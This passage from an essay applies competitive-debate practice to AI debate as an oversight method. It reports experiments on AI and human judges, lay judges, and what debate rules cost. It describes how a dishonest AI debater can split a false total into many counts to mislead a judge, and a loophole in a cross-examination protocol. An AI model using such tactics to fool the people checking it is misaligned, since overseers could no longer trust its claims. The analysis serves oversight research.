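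Three copies of one model are much less independent. The researchers also instructed some copies to start with a true general belief about the topic and others with a false one, which kept their accuracy near 50%. Using seven copies didn't significantly help. When three copies had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% on panels of seven judges drawn from different models. Those judges also had different assigned personalities, so it isn't clear whether the mix of models or the personalities caused the gain. Discussion after the debate barely changed people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

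These results slightly favour having judges vote separately, as in policy debate, over having them confer, as in British parliamentary debate. They also suggest that ballots should record the judge's confidence. In the human experiments, judges were right 61% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

### Lay judges

Tournaments use lay judges mainly to make debaters slow down. AI debate can use a word limit instead, and it already has plenty of judges who know less than the debaters.

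The experiments give little reason to choose an even less capable judge. Carro and colleagues' participants weren't experts, and they were still wrong 42% of the time after a debate. Barnes and colleagues began with online workers but worried that the workers rushed. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the weakest judges made basic arithmetic mistakes when they did try to check a critic's claims.

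### What the rules cost

A rule that restrains a dishonest debater usually restrains an honest one too, as Kenton and colleagues' word limits did. In the physics debates, limiting each round to one claim made evasion harder, but it also removed context, which often left short statements ambiguous.

Narrowing the dispute also depends on the honest debater knowing where the mistake is. Suppose a dishonest debater divides a false total into 1,024 smaller counts, eight of which are wrong. An opponent who can't tell which ones are wrong has to guess which half to challenge, then which half of that, and so on. After ten guesses, the debate is about a single count, which has less than a 1% chance of being wrong. If the judge checks it and finds it correct, the dishonest debater wins.

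Rules also give debaters new things to exploit. Under the National Speech & Debate Association's *Evidence Rules for Policy, Public Forum, Lincoln-Douglas, and Big Questions Debate* (2022), debaters should act in good faith when using both evidence and the evidence rules. A debater loses the debate under the National Forensic Association's rules if they accuse an opponent of a violation during a round and then refuse to file a formal complaint.

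The untested version of cross-examination for teams of two has a loophole of this kind. A team that suspects its opponents of changing their story can challenge them. The challengers' absent partner then sees two answers and wins the debate by picking the one that the opponents' absent partner wrote. One reader of the proposal pointed out that a blind guess would be right half the time, so a team that expects to lose should challenge even if its opponents have been perfectly consistent.
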